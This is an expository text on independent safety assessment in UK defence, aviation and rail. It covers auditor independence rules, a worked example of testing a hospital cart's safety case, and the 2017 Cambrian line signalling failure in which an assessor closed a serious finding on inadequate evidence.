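The 2011 guidance changed little about how auditors are funded or appointed, although DE&S's working group had asked about both as well as about roles. The project team usually hires the auditor, but it may tell the contractor to do so if it finds the auditor's competence and scope of work acceptable. A project team has to deliver equipment on time and within budget, and a serious objection from the auditor threatens both.

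The team may overrule the auditor if it records "a robust justification". This has some value, because a regulator or an inquiry can later read the reasons, and an official may hesitate to put a weak one in writing. But the requirement only helps when the auditor has objected, and it does little to prevent an accident if nobody outside the team reads the justification beforehand.

A project may also buy the work at a firm price, if the contract specifies the number of site audits, documents and meetings. The auditor then receives the same fee whatever the verdict, which is better than payment on approval. But the auditor must pay for any extra inquiry. If an entry in the hazard log looks odd, the auditor can accept the explanation or spend three unpaid days checking it. An allowance for unplanned work would reduce this problem, though the guidance does not suggest one.

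The prospect of future work adds to the pressure. In 2011 the ministry's policy was to choose auditors from a list of approved companies, many of which would presumably want to work for it again. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat has since tested what happens when the audited firm no longer chooses and pays its auditor.

DE&S warns projects against cutting an auditor's scope to save money. It says that correcting a fault after an inadequate audit costs far more than an adequate audit would have, though it gives no figures. It tells auditors who lack the resources to do the job properly to raise the matter with "the appropriate person or organisation", which will often be the customer who set the budget.

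### A contract from 2015

The Ministry of Defence's *Statement of Work for Independent Safety Auditor* (2015), which cites the 2011 guidance as a source, applied these ideas to a deployable system for air surveillance and control. The auditor had to be independent of the ministry, the project team, its suppliers and its safety consultants. Every individual had to hold a degree and be a chartered member of a relevant institution.

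The auditor was to work "under the direction and control" of the project's safety manager, a phrase that does not appear in the 2011 model. The auditor needed the safety manager's acceptance for its people, its audit plan and everything it delivered. The manager also sat on the safety committee and the working group whose work the auditor was meant to review.

Under the contract, the ministry could comment on the draft audit plan and require changes, but audit reports and reports to the safety committee were exempt from this review because they were independent advice. The safety manager could therefore influence what the auditor examined but had no formal right to edit the findings. Influence over the plan may matter more than influence over the reports, because an auditor who never examines an assumption will have nothing to report about it.

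Much of the specified work consisted of meetings. The auditor was to attend three two-day hazard workshops, eight working group meetings and three committee meetings, 17 days in all. The emphasis on meetings and documents was reasonable because the contract covered the period before the main investment decision. No equipment had yet been chosen, so there was none to test.

The requirement that the auditor help mark the bids is harder to defend. The auditor was one of three people scoring the bidders' answers on safety. An auditor who stayed with the project would later have had to judge equipment from a company whose answers they had already scored. DE&S allows auditors to assess tenders but warns that this could compromise their independence.

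In 2016 DE&S issued further guidance on choosing auditors and writing their contracts. Two years later the same project team sent out a tender letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Provision of External Safety Adviser (ESA) Support to the SACC DT* (2018). Its heading invited bids for an "External Safety Adviser", but its second paragraph described the requirement as independent safety auditor support. A covering letter is weak evidence about how the work went. Still, this one repeated the confusion that the 2011 guidance was meant to end, although the team had cited that guidance.

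### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The MAA last revised RA 5012 on 28 November 2025, and this version was still in force in May 2026, according to the update record in the Military Aviation Authority's *Type Airworthiness Engineering (TAE) 5000 Series Regulatory Articles* (2026). A contractor who acts as technical evaluator should work only for the owner of the safety assessment, and not through the manufacturer. The revision added a rule that generally excludes ministry evaluators whose current job includes giving technical advice on the same aircraft, which addresses the old overlap between advising and assessing.

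Other parts of the rule are weaker. The only sentence with the status of a regulation is that the owner "shall own and manage" the safety assessment. The two independent reviews come under "acceptable means of compliance", which uses "should". The warning that auditors must not be "unduly influenced by commercial, peer or rank / status pressures" is only guidance, and it comes with no procedure for preventing such pressure. The 2025 revision also specified that the evaluator's analysis should be "proportionate", and gave the owner a say in any assessment of the aircraft's handling and its crew's workload.

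The Military Aviation Authority encourages the auditor and evaluator to work alongside the ministry and the manufacturer, so that their assessments fit the project schedule. This may reveal problems early, when they are cheap to fix. By contrast, the Independent Safety Assurance Working Group advises buyers in all industries that some delay may be unavoidable. If a review must fit the schedule, the assessor may run out of time for questions that nobody anticipated.

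Under guidance in RA 5012, the safety assessment should address any difference between an aircraft's use or surroundings and those assumed in its certification. The Nimrod's later refuelling equipment would have raised the same kind of question.

Outside aviation, independent safety auditors are still not universal. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee* lists the auditor as a possible member of a project's safety committee "if appointed". The ministry's general audit manual, *JSP 815 Annex H* (September 2026), asks for auditors to be independent of the activity "whenever possible" and requires them to be free from conflicts of interest in all circumstances.

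The check on teams that disregard advice is now stronger. DE&S (2024) requires that the senior official responsible for a programme be told when a team does not follow appropriate specialist advice, whereas the 2011 guidance required only a record. The new rule involves someone above the project team before the equipment enters service, although that person also wants the programme to succeed.

### Evidence that the changes work

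Most of the published evidence concerns the regulator. In 2012 the MAA External Audit Panel marked many of Haddon-Cave's recommendations "completed", often because the MAA had issued the relevant regulation. For example, the panel counted the requirement for a single, concise safety case as complete because the rules now contained it, but did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter or more consistent. On other subjects, the panel also read a sample of the MAA's audit reports and heard from duty holders, who understood the regulator's role and regarded it as independent. A second audit in 2014 judged the MAA effective and "fit for purpose", according to the MAA External Audit Panel (2017).

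In 2019 the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) reported from its own audits that people poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially when buying new aircraft. Teams collected evidence but often neglected the argument that should connect it to a claim of safety. Some began the safety case after the design was final and produced what the MAA called an "apologetic Safety Case", the best argument they could make from the evidence they had. The MAA responded by requiring a safety case from the start of procurement, with versions due before each of the two main investment decisions, during test flying and in service.

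These findings reflect well on the regulator, which looked beyond whether the documents existed and published an unwelcome answer. They reflect less well on the reviewers whom the projects hired. Nearly nine years after the MAA opened, weak arguments were still common enough for it to rewrite the rule. Neither the 2012 audit's findings on the recommendations nor the 2019 report records how often an auditor's objection changed a design or how often a project team overruled one. DE&S's working group had asked for a way to monitor auditors' effectiveness, but the 2011 guidance does not provide one.

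## How an assessor tests a safety case, step by step

Terms of reference give an assessor the right to examine a system, but the assessor still has to decide where to look. British engineers and regulators have published detailed advice on how to do this. Checking a safety case for completeness involves many of the same steps as testing it, but produces different records.

The maker of the warehouse cart can serve as an example again. It now offers a hospital a larger cart, the Mark 2, to carry meals and linen along public corridors. Fully loaded, the Mark 2 weighs twice as much as the first model but has the same brakes. The maker has copied over its warehouse hazard log, added some entries for the hospital and closed all 60. It closed three of them wrongly:

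- "Cart strikes a person in its path" cites the 200 stopping tests of the old, lighter cart.
- "Sensor fails to detect a person" cites tests with standing adults, although people in a hospital may use wheelchairs or fall to the floor.
- "Cart blocks an escape route" cites an old report that the battery lasts a full shift, which has no bearing on where the cart stops if something else fails.

The hospital hires an assessor, who knows none of this.

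### Fixing scope and access

The assessor starts with a plan. *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), by the ISA Working Group, the committee behind the code of practice, says that whoever writes the plan should understand the system, its surroundings and the harm it could do. An assessor who knows brakes and sensors might bring in a specialist in hospital fire safety, and the two would then have to agree who covers the fire doors. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022), a manual for Britain's nuclear inspectors, warns that specialists leave gaps when each assumes the other is covering a subject where their fields overlap.

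The plan should state that the assessor's opinion applies to the final version of the safety case and that any review of drafts is preparation. It should also leave time to redirect the review, since weak evidence in one area may mean the assessor has to examine another much more closely. Dallas allows deadlines to affect which job an inspector does first, but not how thoroughly the inspector does it.

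Assessors also need access to the data behind the reports. Froome argues that a contractor should not withhold failure data on the grounds that analysing it is not an auditor's job. In practice, access may depend on the contract, as it does in British defence when an auditor wants to enter another company's premises.

In a completeness check, the reviewer accepts the maker's list of documents as the scope. The plan contains document titles and meeting dates but no questions about the cart, and the final report may not identify the version reviewed.

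### Reading the argument before the evidence

Dallas tells inspectors to avoid passive reading. Before opening most of the documents, an inspector should work out what a good submission would have to cover. The cart's assessor could spend a morning with the hospital's floor plans and list ramps, lifts, fire doors, patients on the floor and rooms the cart must never enter. Such a list is most useful for finding omissions, because an assessor who starts with the maker's documents has nothing to remind them of subjects the documents leave out.

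The assessor then turns to the argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, describes a review in stages. The reviewer first identifies the claims, assumptions and evidence, then checks for circular reasoning, unsupported claims and steps that need more explanation. After that, the reviewer criticises the reasoning and finally audits the evidence. If the argument fails an early stage, the reviewer may as well stop, since an argument can seem weak because its author explained it badly.

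This order helps because impressive evidence can be irrelevant. Two hundred successful tests, for example, may not support the claim the assessor is checking. The standard also recommends checking whether separate pieces of evidence are independent. If the engineers took the braking figures for a simulation of the cart from the tests, the simulation would add little to the test evidence.

*Safety cases*, the current guide from the nuclear regulator ONR, expects a safety case to identify its weaknesses and uncertainties, and to disclose where artificial intelligence was used to draft text or compile arguments. An assessor has reason to be suspicious of a case that admits no weaknesses.

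Software can do some of the early structural checks, and a reviewer who is checking only for completeness might do no more than these checks. The reviewer's comments would then cover broken references and missing sections, but not whether each conclusion follows from its evidence.

### Listing the assumptions

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how to find assumptions by challenging each claim and the definitions it uses. In its example, the makers of an insulin pump claim that it is "adequately safe for routine use". They define the pump by its design document, routine use by the user's guide, and the hazards by the hazard log. They therefore assume that the factory builds what the document describes, that nobody modifies the pump, that hospital staff follow the guide and that the log is complete. The last assumption is false, because the log covers low blood sugar,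 high blood sugar and infection but omits reactions to the pump's materials, which patients had with earlier pumps.

Hawkins wants developers to challenge their own argument as they write it, and independent reviewers to challenge it again using knowledge from outside the project. The paper applies the method only to this simplified pump, so it offers little evidence of how well the method would work on a large project.

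The cart's assessor can do the same with the claim that the Mark 2 is safe in hospital corridors. The maker assumes, without having written it down, that corridors are level, that the sensor can detect everyone in them, and that a stalled cart is only a nuisance. Dallas observes that such assumptions tend to emerge where a submission differs from what the inspector expected, which is another reason to write down those expectations first.

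An assessor can challenge a conclusion in two ways. In a rebuttal, the assessor has evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a report of a Mark 2 hitting someone. In undercutting, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls it, the evidence is still true but no longer supports the conclusion. The group's example is a driver doing 80 mph, who seems to be breaking the speed limit until we learn that the road is private. The hospital's ramp similarly undercuts the cart's stopping tests. A determined critic can always think of another such objection, so the assessor has to judge which ones are realistic.

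A reviewer checking for completeness would confirm that the safety case has a section headed "Assumptions". The records of that review would contain either no list of assumptions from the assessor or one identical to the maker's.

### Marking inherited claims

Next, the assessor marks every claim that the maker carried over from the first cart. The ISA Working Group treats reuse as a warning sign because the developers may not adequately understand how a reused part behaves. It also warns that long experience with similar systems can lead to errors by making people complacent. The maker's good record in warehouses therefore doesn't justify a lighter review.

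The assessor can start by checking dates, because any test report older than the Mark 2 must describe a different cart. Suppose 34 of the 60 entries cite such reports, including the three that the maker closed wrongly. Some of the 34 may still be sound, because a warning light, for example, may work the same way on both carts, but somebody has to show that for each entry.

A completeness check would establish that all 34 reports exist and carry approval signatures. Records of such a check list the report numbers without noting which cart each report concerns.

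### Ranking assumptions by consequence

The assessor can't investigate everything in equal depth. The ISA Working Group bases the depth of a review on how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do at worst. It warns against basing it on the risk claimed in the safety case, because a case that badly underestimated the risk would then get a light review, which could easily miss the mistake.

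The assessor then asks, for each assumption, who would get hurt if it were false and how badly. The maker graded the blocked escape route as minor because people in a warehouse can walk around a stalled cart, but nurses evacuating patients in beds can't. The assessor puts this entry and the other two that were wrongly closed in a group of 12 where a false assumption could lead to death or severe injury.

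A weaker assessor would copy the maker's risk grades or spend the same few minutes on every entry. Either habit is visible in the assessor's working papers, because the amount of checking follows the maker's grades or hardly varies.

### Choosing which hazards to sample

Suppose the assessor picks 10 of the 60 entries at random and recognises any wrong closure among them. Fifty entries remain unread, so the chance of missing the first wrong closure is 50/60. If the assessor misses that one, the chance of missing the second is 49/59, and then 48/58 for the third. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

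1 − (50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 43%.

A sample of 20 raises this to about 71%, and the assessor would have to read 38 entries to reach 95%. Choosing a better group to sample from can do more than reading extra entries:

| Entries the assessor reads | Chance of finding at least one wrong closure | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at random from all 60 | 43% | 0.4% |
| 20 at random from all 60 | 71% | 3% |
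| 10 at random from the 34 inherited entries | 66% | 2% |
| 10 at random from the 12 most serious entries | 100% | 55% |

The 100% figure assumes that all three wrong closures are among the 12 serious entries. The assessor leaves only two of those entries unread, so at least one wrong closure must be among the entries read. If wrong closures were equally likely anywhere in the log, ranking by consequence would leave the chance of finding at least one at 43%, but it would still direct the search to the dangerous ones. The assessor would have an 83% chance of catching any particular wrong closure among the 12, compared with 17% when sampling from the whole log.

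Dallas advises inspectors who are short of time to take fewer samples but examine each one just as thoroughly. If an assessor skims 20 entries and notices only half of the wrong closures among them, the chance of finding at least one falls from 71% to about 42%. Reading 10 entries properly gives almost the same chance, and the assessor understands those 10 much better.

Dallas also suggests that three or four samples are enough for most inspections. That works well for widespread faults. If the maker had wrongly closed 20 of 60 hazards, four random entries would include at least one of them about 81% of the time. If it had wrongly closed only three, the chance would fall to about 19%. The advice is therefore safest when the inspector chooses samples from serious or novel matters and can take more if something looks wrong.

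An assessor who finds one weakness should assume that there are others like it. Checking further samples for only that weakness takes much less time than a full check. Once the cart's assessor discovers that the stopping tests used the old model, they can quickly check the dates in the other entries to see where the same thing may have happened.

The inspector should normally choose the samples, because the operator might choose its best work. Dallas also recommends taking some samples from less significant areas. For the cart, a few random entries would help guard against mistakes in the assessor's ranking.

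Sampling the log cannot reveal a hazard that the maker never listed. The hospital has an MRI scanner with a magnet strong enough to drag a steel cart across the room. Warehouses don't have MRI scanners, so the maker never thought of the hazard. The assessor could read all 60 entries, correct the three wrong closures and still miss it. The assessor would have to find it through the list of expectations drawn up at the start, accident reports from other hospitals, a walk along the route, or a conversation with the scanner staff.

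A completeness check might cover all 60 log entries, because confirming that each has a closing date takes little time. The report could then truthfully claim 100% coverage, so a reader should also check how the assessor chose which entries to examine in depth and whether the assessor added any hazards.

### Following a hazard down to the raw data

For each hazard in the sample, the assessor follows the argument from the top-level claim down to the original measurements. Engineers often call this a vertical slice, and Dallas calls it a "deep thin slice". The slice covers little of the safety case but can expose faults in how people produced the rest.

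The slice for "cart strikes a person" begins with the claim that the Mark 2 stops in time. The log entry cites a summary, which gives a stopping distance of 1 metre "at full load". In the full test report, the assessor finds that "full load" meant the load of the first cart, and that the readings from individual runs carry that cart's serial number. The summary's statement was accurate when written but became misleading when the maker copied it into a new safety case, so nobody need have lied.

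An engineer may assure the assessor that the brakes have ample spare capacity. Dallas accepts an unsupported assurance in limited circumstances, for example if the matter is not central to the case, or if the speaker is competent and stating a fact rather than an opinion. The record should name the person who gave it. If the matter is central, as the brakes are here, the inspector should insist on evidence, even if somebody has to repeat the original work.

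The assessor ends the slice by inspecting the equipment and the place where it is used, because a plant may differ from its documents. The assessor walks the route with a loaded cart and finds a ramp between two buildings.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's example of auditing evidence shows how easily a reviewer can stop too soon. If a safety case claims that all hazards in the log are closed, the reviewer should check the log. For the Mark 2, all the hazards are closed, so the claim would pass a completeness check. If the reviewer stopped there, their notes would end at the log or the summary, and their correspondence would contain no request for raw data.

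### Calculating and testing independently

The ISA Working Group contrasts lighter and more rigorous ways of checking the same material. A reviewer might judge whether a calculation looks plausible, or might repeat it, try another method and vary the inputs. With test results, a reviewer might check whether the figures are believable, or might examine how the tests were run and whether they apply to the system being assessed.

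The cart's assessor first repeats the stopping calculation. The new cart weighs twice as much as the old one and has the same braking force, so its braking distance doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 metres. It also travels 0.2 metres before the brakes take hold, so it needs 1.8 metres to stop, just within the sensor's 2-metre range.

The assessor then varies the slope. Going down a 1-in-20 ramp, the cart loses about two-fifths of its braking to gravity. It now needs about 2.6 metres to brake and 2.8 metres in total to stop, so it would hit someone even though the sensor had detected them correctly. An assessor who had only updated the weight would have missed this.

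A calculation can be wrong too, so the assessor asks the maker to run loaded carts down the ramp towards a padded dummy, and watches. The dummy stands in some runs and lies on the floor in others. Watching the maker's tests costs less than running separate ones, but the assessor should choose the conditions. Froome adds that an assessor may make separate estimates of reliability, or study how people are likely to behave around the equipment.

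A reviewer checking for completeness would accept the certificate from the original tests. The file would contain no calculation by the assessor, and every number in the assessor's report would come from the maker.

### Grading the findings

The assessor records the objections as findings and grades them by seriousness. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises reviewers to be specific, because authors can do more with a comment about a gap in coverage than with a complaint that the argument is insufficient. For the cart, a useful finding would be that the maker has not shown that a fully loaded Mark 2 can stop for a person on the ramp. The assessor gives this the highest grade, which means that the hospital should not use the cart on the ramp until the maker has resolved the finding. An outdated page reference in the maintenance manual gets the lowest grade.

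Nuclear inspectors rate a whole submission green, amber or red. Amber means they consider withholding permission, and red means they withhold it. Dallas tells them to rate what the operator formally submitted, without credit for improvements the inspectors later prompted. This rule is sensible because a poor submission shows that the operator's internal checks failed, even if months of help later made it acceptable. An independent assessor can preserve the same evidence by keeping a finding's original grade on record after closing it.

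According to the ISA Working Group, the client may comment on a draft report but may not veto it or require changes. The draft is worth keeping so that a later reader can ask why a serious finding became minor in the final version without new evidence. A completeness check may have few findings to downgrade, since most of them concern wording and format.

### Closing the findings

An assessor needs more than a reply to close a finding. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) says assurance case authors should justify any difference between the conditions in which they gathered evidence and those the claim covers. An assessor can derive a working rule from this, which is to close a finding only if the evidence concerns the same system version, use and claim as the finding.

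The maker's first replies about the Mark 2 all look reasonable:

| Finding | The maker's reply | Same version? | Same use? | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart may not stop on the ramp | Stopping tests of a loaded Mark 2 on a level track | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sensor may miss a person on the floor | Tests in the hospital with the first model's sensor, which the Mark 2 no longer uses | No | Yes | Yes |
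| Stalled cart may block an escape route | Records from a hospital trial showing that the Mark 2 rarely breaks down | Yes | Yes | No |

All three findings stay open. The maker then limits the cart to 1 metre per second on the ramp, which cuts the calculated stopping distance to about 0.8 metres. It repeats the tests on the ramp with a fully loaded Mark 2. The assessor can close the first finding if the results support this figure.

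The maker can still use old evidence under this rule. If both carts have the same emergency stop button, the maker can cite the earlier tests of the button once it has shown that the wiring and software behind it are also unchanged. That comparison then becomes part of the evidence about the Mark 2. Evidence that satisfies the rule can still be weak. A single successful run on the ramp would meet all three conditions but prove very little. Assessors can also raise the right question and accept a poor answer, as happened with the signalling on the Cambrian line in Wales.

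Hawkins lists five ways for developers to respond to a challenge. They can rebut it, change the system or the argument, give further grounds for confidence, rely on measures during operation, or monitor the system in use. A challenge answered in either of the last two ways is difficult to close before the system enters service. In the pump example, the claim that staff use the device correctly depends partly on training records and audit reports that don't exist yet. It would be better to leave such a finding open, with a due date and a named person responsible, than to close it because the evidence has been promised.

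Adding a missing hazard to the log doesn't resolve it either. After listing the allergic reaction, Hawkins gives it its own safety claim, which the developers must support. The cart's maker would likewise have to show how it will keep the Mark 2 out of the scanner room.

In a completeness check, a reply is enough to close a finding. The record contains only "response received, closed", without the assessor's reasons or the version of the evidence. A batch of closures the day before an approval meeting is another reason to look more closely.

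### Giving an opinion

The ISA Working Group expects assessors to justify their conclusions with argument and evidence, just as the safety case should. In the opinion on the cart, the assessor should therefore identify the version and the hospital route, explain which hazards they examined in depth and which only briefly, and list the findings that remain open. If the ramp is now safe but the scanner problem remains, the assessor might support using the cart only in a building without a scanner, provided the maker has also resolved the findings on the sensor and the escape route.

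Dallas asks nuclear inspectors to imagine defending their judgement at an inquiry long after the assessment. They would have to show that they did what a reasonable, suitably qualified person would have done. The cart's assessor could show this with the list of expectations, the reasons for choosing each sample, the stopping calculation and the notes from the ramp. A reviewer who had only checked for completeness could not, because they would have only a list of documents and a signature.

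## The Cambrian line: the right question, the wrong answer accepted

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Welsh coast without the temporary speed limits that the signalling system should have sent them. The signallers did not know, because their screen showed every limit as loaded. Before the new signalling opened, its independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, had asked for proof that the component that later failed had been fully assessed. Unlike QinetiQ on the Nimrod, Lloyd's Register Rail had read what it was given and noticed that this proof was missing, but it then accepted a document that did not provide it.

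### A restart at Machynlleth

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli and have no signals beside the track. A control centre at Machynlleth radios each train permission to proceed, along with the speed limits on its route. A screen in the cab displays the limit, and equipment on the train supervises its speed. The system was Great Britain's pilot of the European Rail Traffic Management System, a common signalling standard. Ansaldo STS, a signalling company now part of Hitachi, supplied the equipment. Network Rail, which owns the track, had it fully in service by March 2011.

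In October 2017 the coast line had seven temporary speed limits, all near level crossings. They slowed trains so that people had time to see one coming and get across.

Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the radio block centre, the computer that sends trains their permissions, restarted. A train at Machynlleth had requested a stretch of track that it had already given up to another train, and the software was designed to restart when it detected such a conflict. This happened ten to twelve times a year. The signallers followed their usual procedure and let trains move again at about 11:19.

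The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) report *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) says that the first three trains of the morning passed through the area without any driver reporting a problem, although drivers are supposed to know the temporary speed limits from weekly notices. At about 10:02 the fourth train approached a level crossing between Barmouth and Llanaber at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h. At that speed, someone at the crossing would have had 7.5 seconds' warning instead of 20. The driver reported the fault, and a technician found that the system was sending no temporary limits to any train.

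Nobody was hurt, and many of the missing limits were at places where trains were already slow because of a station or a permanent limit. But RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), pointed out that the result could have been serious if people had been on a crossing, or if a missing limit had been meant to protect trains from damaged track.

### One thread for the trains and the screen

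The radio block centre's memory kept permanent speed limits through a restart but lost temporary ones. A second system, GEST, held its own copy of the temporary limits and sent them back after each restart. The signallers then compared the limits on GEST's screen with a printed list. If the two matched, they clicked a button that let the trains run.

The design depended on that comparison. Under the European specification, the equipment could let a train exceed its safe speed or distance no more than twice in a billion hours of running, which required SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level. Ansaldo had designed GEST only to SIL 2 and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. The check could do so only if the limits shown on the screen were read back from the radio block centre by a separate route from the one used to load them.

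Suppose that GEST fails to reload the limits after one restart in 1,000, and that the screen independently wrongly shows them as loaded one time in 1,000. Both would fail together once in a million restarts, or about once in 90,000 years at eleven restarts a year. If a single fault causes both failures, they happen together once in 1,000 restarts, or about once in 90 years, and the signallers' check adds no protection, however carefully they do it.

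GEST had this weakness. Its server program consisted of several threads, parts of a program that run side by side. One thread exchanged messages with the radio block centre and another with the signallers' screen. Between these two, the "Operation thread" passed the limits to the radio block centre. It also compared the limits the centre held with those the signallers had entered. The screen could then mark each limit with green flags if the two versions agreed or red flags if they did not.

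When the Operation thread stopped, trains no longer received their speed limits. The screen changed only when the thread reported a change, so it kept showing the green flags from before the restart. Automatic alarms monitored the connections at either end, which were still working, but no alarm monitored the Operation thread. GEST still enabled the button for letting trains run.

RAIB thinks the Operation thread most likely stopped because it encountered a corrupted entry in GEST's database. Engineers reproduced the failure this way on a replica in France. RAIB could not be certain, because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the event log while trying to get the trains running again. The doubt concerns only the trigger, since anything that stopped the thread could have had the same effect.

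### A claim inherited from an unfinished railway

GEST grew out of software for a Spanish high-speed line. Ansaldo adapted it for the Cambrian lines and the LGV Est, a high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg. For a reusable product like this, railway standards provide for a "generic product safety case", which states the conditions under which the product meets its safety target. Ansaldo did not write one for GEST.

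Instead, it argued from the French project. Its safety report stated that the French product "meets safety requirements and achieves the required SIL 2 integrity level", and a supporting analysis dealt with the differences between the French and Welsh uses. Network Rail countersigned the report.

The French product had no service record for the Cambrian system to rely on. The French line did not commission its system until 20 December 2013, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter from the rail regulator ORR (Stewart, 2020). That was more than two and a half years after the Cambrian system was fully in use. Ansaldo's report did not mention that the French design was incomplete and might change.

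The claim would also have been too narrow, even if correct. Bearfield, Van Gulijk and Thomas (2022), in *Redefining rail systems verification and validation*, argue that integrity levels belong to functions of a working railway, and that certifying a sub-system by itself is a poor substitute. On the Cambrian lines, the function was to give trains the right temporary speed limits after a restart, which depended on GEST, the radio block centre and a signaller reading a screen. A SIL 2 grade for GEST could not show that this combination reached SIL 4.

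The two railways also used GEST differently. In France, track maintenance staff entered the limits at a terminal away from the signallers. After every restart, the signallers would have had to ask those staff to check the limits and unlock the system. To avoid this, the project reconfigured the French radio block centre to keep temporary limits in memory that survives a restart, and to manage them to SIL 4. The finished French system therefore no longer needed the check that failed in Wales, and by RAIB's account the change removed the danger unintentionally.

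Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales, even after the line opened. It told RAIB that it had not thought this necessary, because the signallers were already checking the screen.

### The finding and the reply

Lloyd's Register Rail reviewed the safety case before it went to Network Rail's System Review Panel, the expert group that decided whether to accept it. The assessor put one finding about GEST in category 1, the most serious. The assessor had seen no report showing a full independent safety assessment of "the correct GEST LGVEE baseline", the French version on which the Welsh one was based, and asked Ansaldo for a copy.

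This was a good finding because Lloyd's Register Rail had identified the inherited claim and specified what evidence the claim needed and which version that evidence had to cover.

Ansaldo replied that GEST had no product safety case because its French customer, the state railway SNCF, had not required one. Hitachi later told RAIB that writing one would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. The analysis was still needed either way, and RAIB judged that Ansaldo's other safety documents were not an adequate substitute because they did not identify how dependable GEST had to be when it stored and reloaded the limits.

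Instead of the assessment, Ansaldo sent SNCF's comments on an Ansaldo document about the safety of the entire French signalling system. Five of the issues SNCF raised concerned GEST, and the French project had closed all five after Ansaldo responded. Lloyd's Register Rail concluded from SNCF's review that GEST had been independently assessed with no significant issues outstanding, and closed its finding.

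Lloyd's Register Rail had asked for a full assessment of GEST. SNCF's comments showed that another railway had looked at the product and raised questions about it, but SNCF was commenting as a customer on a document about a whole railway. It had no reason to ask whether Welsh signallers could trust the screen after a restart. If assessors should close a finding only on evidence about the same version, use and claim, the comments were not sufficient, because they concerned a different use and a different claim.

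Whether SNCF reviewed the same version is less clear. When Network Rail approved the Cambrian system, the French design still kept temporary limits in memory that a restart would erase, so SNCF had reviewed something close to what Wales received. The French design changed later, and after that even a perfect record on the French line could not have supported the Welsh design. Lloyd's Register Rail could hardly have known about the change when it closed the finding, but it could have established that the French design was unfinished and kept the finding open until it had compared the final version with the Welsh one.

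### What the assessor could have done instead

RAIB said that instead of closing the finding, Lloyd's Register Rail could have asked Ansaldo for further justification, such as its safety analysis from the validation phase, or reported the problem to the System Review Panel. Either course would have made it clearer to the panel that GEST had skipped the normal process. RAIB said only that it was "possible" the panel would then have demanded more assurance. That caution seems right, because Network Rail had already countersigned the report containing the French claim.

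Asking Ansaldo for more evidence looks more promising. Ansaldo's own hazard analysis included a requirement that the data on the GEST screen always match the data in the radio block centre. Ansaldo's documents linked this requirement to validation test 27, which covered the screen's interface. RAIB found nothing in that test that would show the requirement was met. Ansaldo also could not produce any written analysis of whether a single failed thread could defeat the requirement.

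An assessor could have followed that requirement as far as test 27 and seen the gap without reading any of GEST's code. The gap alone would not have revealed the shared thread, but to fill it, Ansaldo would have had to explain how the screen got its information.

### Weighing responsibility

RAIB investigates to prevent accidents and does not apportion blame, but it named two underlying factors: Ansaldo's poor understanding of its own system and Network Rail's ineffective checks as client. It discussed the assessor's decision lower down, in explaining how GEST entered service without a product safety case.

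Ansaldo bears the most responsibility, because it designed a safety check that needed two separate data routes and never wrote that need down. Its engineers in France prepared the software requirements, and a team in Spain wrote the software. RAIB thought the Spanish team probably did not know the routes had to be separate. The software specification also omitted an original requirement that regular messages from the radio block centre would permanently update the screen. RAIB did not try to establish how Ansaldo made these omissions, because the companies' processes had changed so much since then.

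European standards gave Network Rail, as client, a significant part in writing the requirements, but it failed to notice the missing requirement for separate routes, the lack of a product safety case, and the reliance on a French version that was liable to change. Network Rail had little experience of this kind of signalling, so it sensibly hired contractors who had worked on similar projects abroad and set up review groups with outside experts.

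Those groups and Lloyd's Register Rail had the relevant expertise, but their written remits did not include critically assessing GEST's system and software requirements, where the crucial requirement was missing. RAIB concluded that Network Rail itself probably lacked the experience and support to review those documents rigorously.

In its summary, RAIB describes the assessor's duty more broadly, writing that both Network Rail and Lloyd's Register Rail "were required to review the design documentation". The two statements are consistent if the assessor had to review the safety documents but not criticise the underlying specifications. On that reading, its remit largely excuses Lloyd's Register Rail for missing the unwritten requirement. The remit does not excuse it for closing the finding, because it had already raised the question and had the authority to keep it open.

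A European conformity body, called a notified body, also assessed the Cambrian system. It had to check the parts that must work the same way across Europe, such as the radio block centre. GEST was not one of these parts, so the notified body did not have to examine in any detail how GEST worked.

Simon French, then Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, said in a statement published with the RAIB report that engineers assemble digital systems from "black boxes", and that it is hard to know how a box can fail if it came off the shelf or from another application. GEST was such a black box to everyone except Ansaldo. The notified body was focused on other things and the client had too little expertise, so the assessor's category 1 finding was probably the best chance of getting someone outside Ansaldo to examine GEST's inner workings.

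### What changed afterwards

RAIB addressed none of its five recommendations to assessors, but gave them two "learning points". The first is that assessors should be especially vigilant when a safety argument rests on an earlier project that did not follow the standard, and should make sure that the earlier use was comparable. The second is that they should understand how broad and thorough another body's review was before accepting its conclusions. Both describe what went wrong with the French review. Learning points carry less weight than recommendations, because ORR must see that the organisations concerned consider each recommendation, and must report back to RAIB on what they did.

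The first recommendation affects assessors through their clients. It calls for a procedure under which the client defines the assessor's role, sets rules for relying on reused systems and decides how closely to review the assessor's work. ORR's decisions on all five recommendations appear in the 2020 letter and three later letters with the same title, Stewart (2021), Stewart (2023) and Stewart (2024).

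| Recommendation | What the companies did | When ORR accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Write a procedure for clients buying safety-critical software | Published an industry standard in September 2022 | March 2023 |
| Review the supplier's safety processes | Hitachi described its improved processes | December 2020 |
| Share lessons from software failures | Set up an online library of case studies | March 2024 |
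| Save data after a failure | Wrote a procedure for extracting it before a restart | May 2021 |
| Make the limits survive a restart | Installed a new system, in use since May 2022 | March 2024 |

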